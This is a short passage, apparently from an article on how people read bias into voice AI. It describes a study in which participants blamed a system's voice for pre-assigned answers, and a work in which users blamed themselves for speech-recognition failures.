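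The researchers had selected the answers in advance and assigned them to voices at random, so the system couldn't have favoured anyone. Still, one participant concluded that "the AI responds better to male voices", and another thought it had been gentler because of a feminine voice. By contrast, some people in *This Wasn't Made for Me* blamed themselves for the recogniser's failures.
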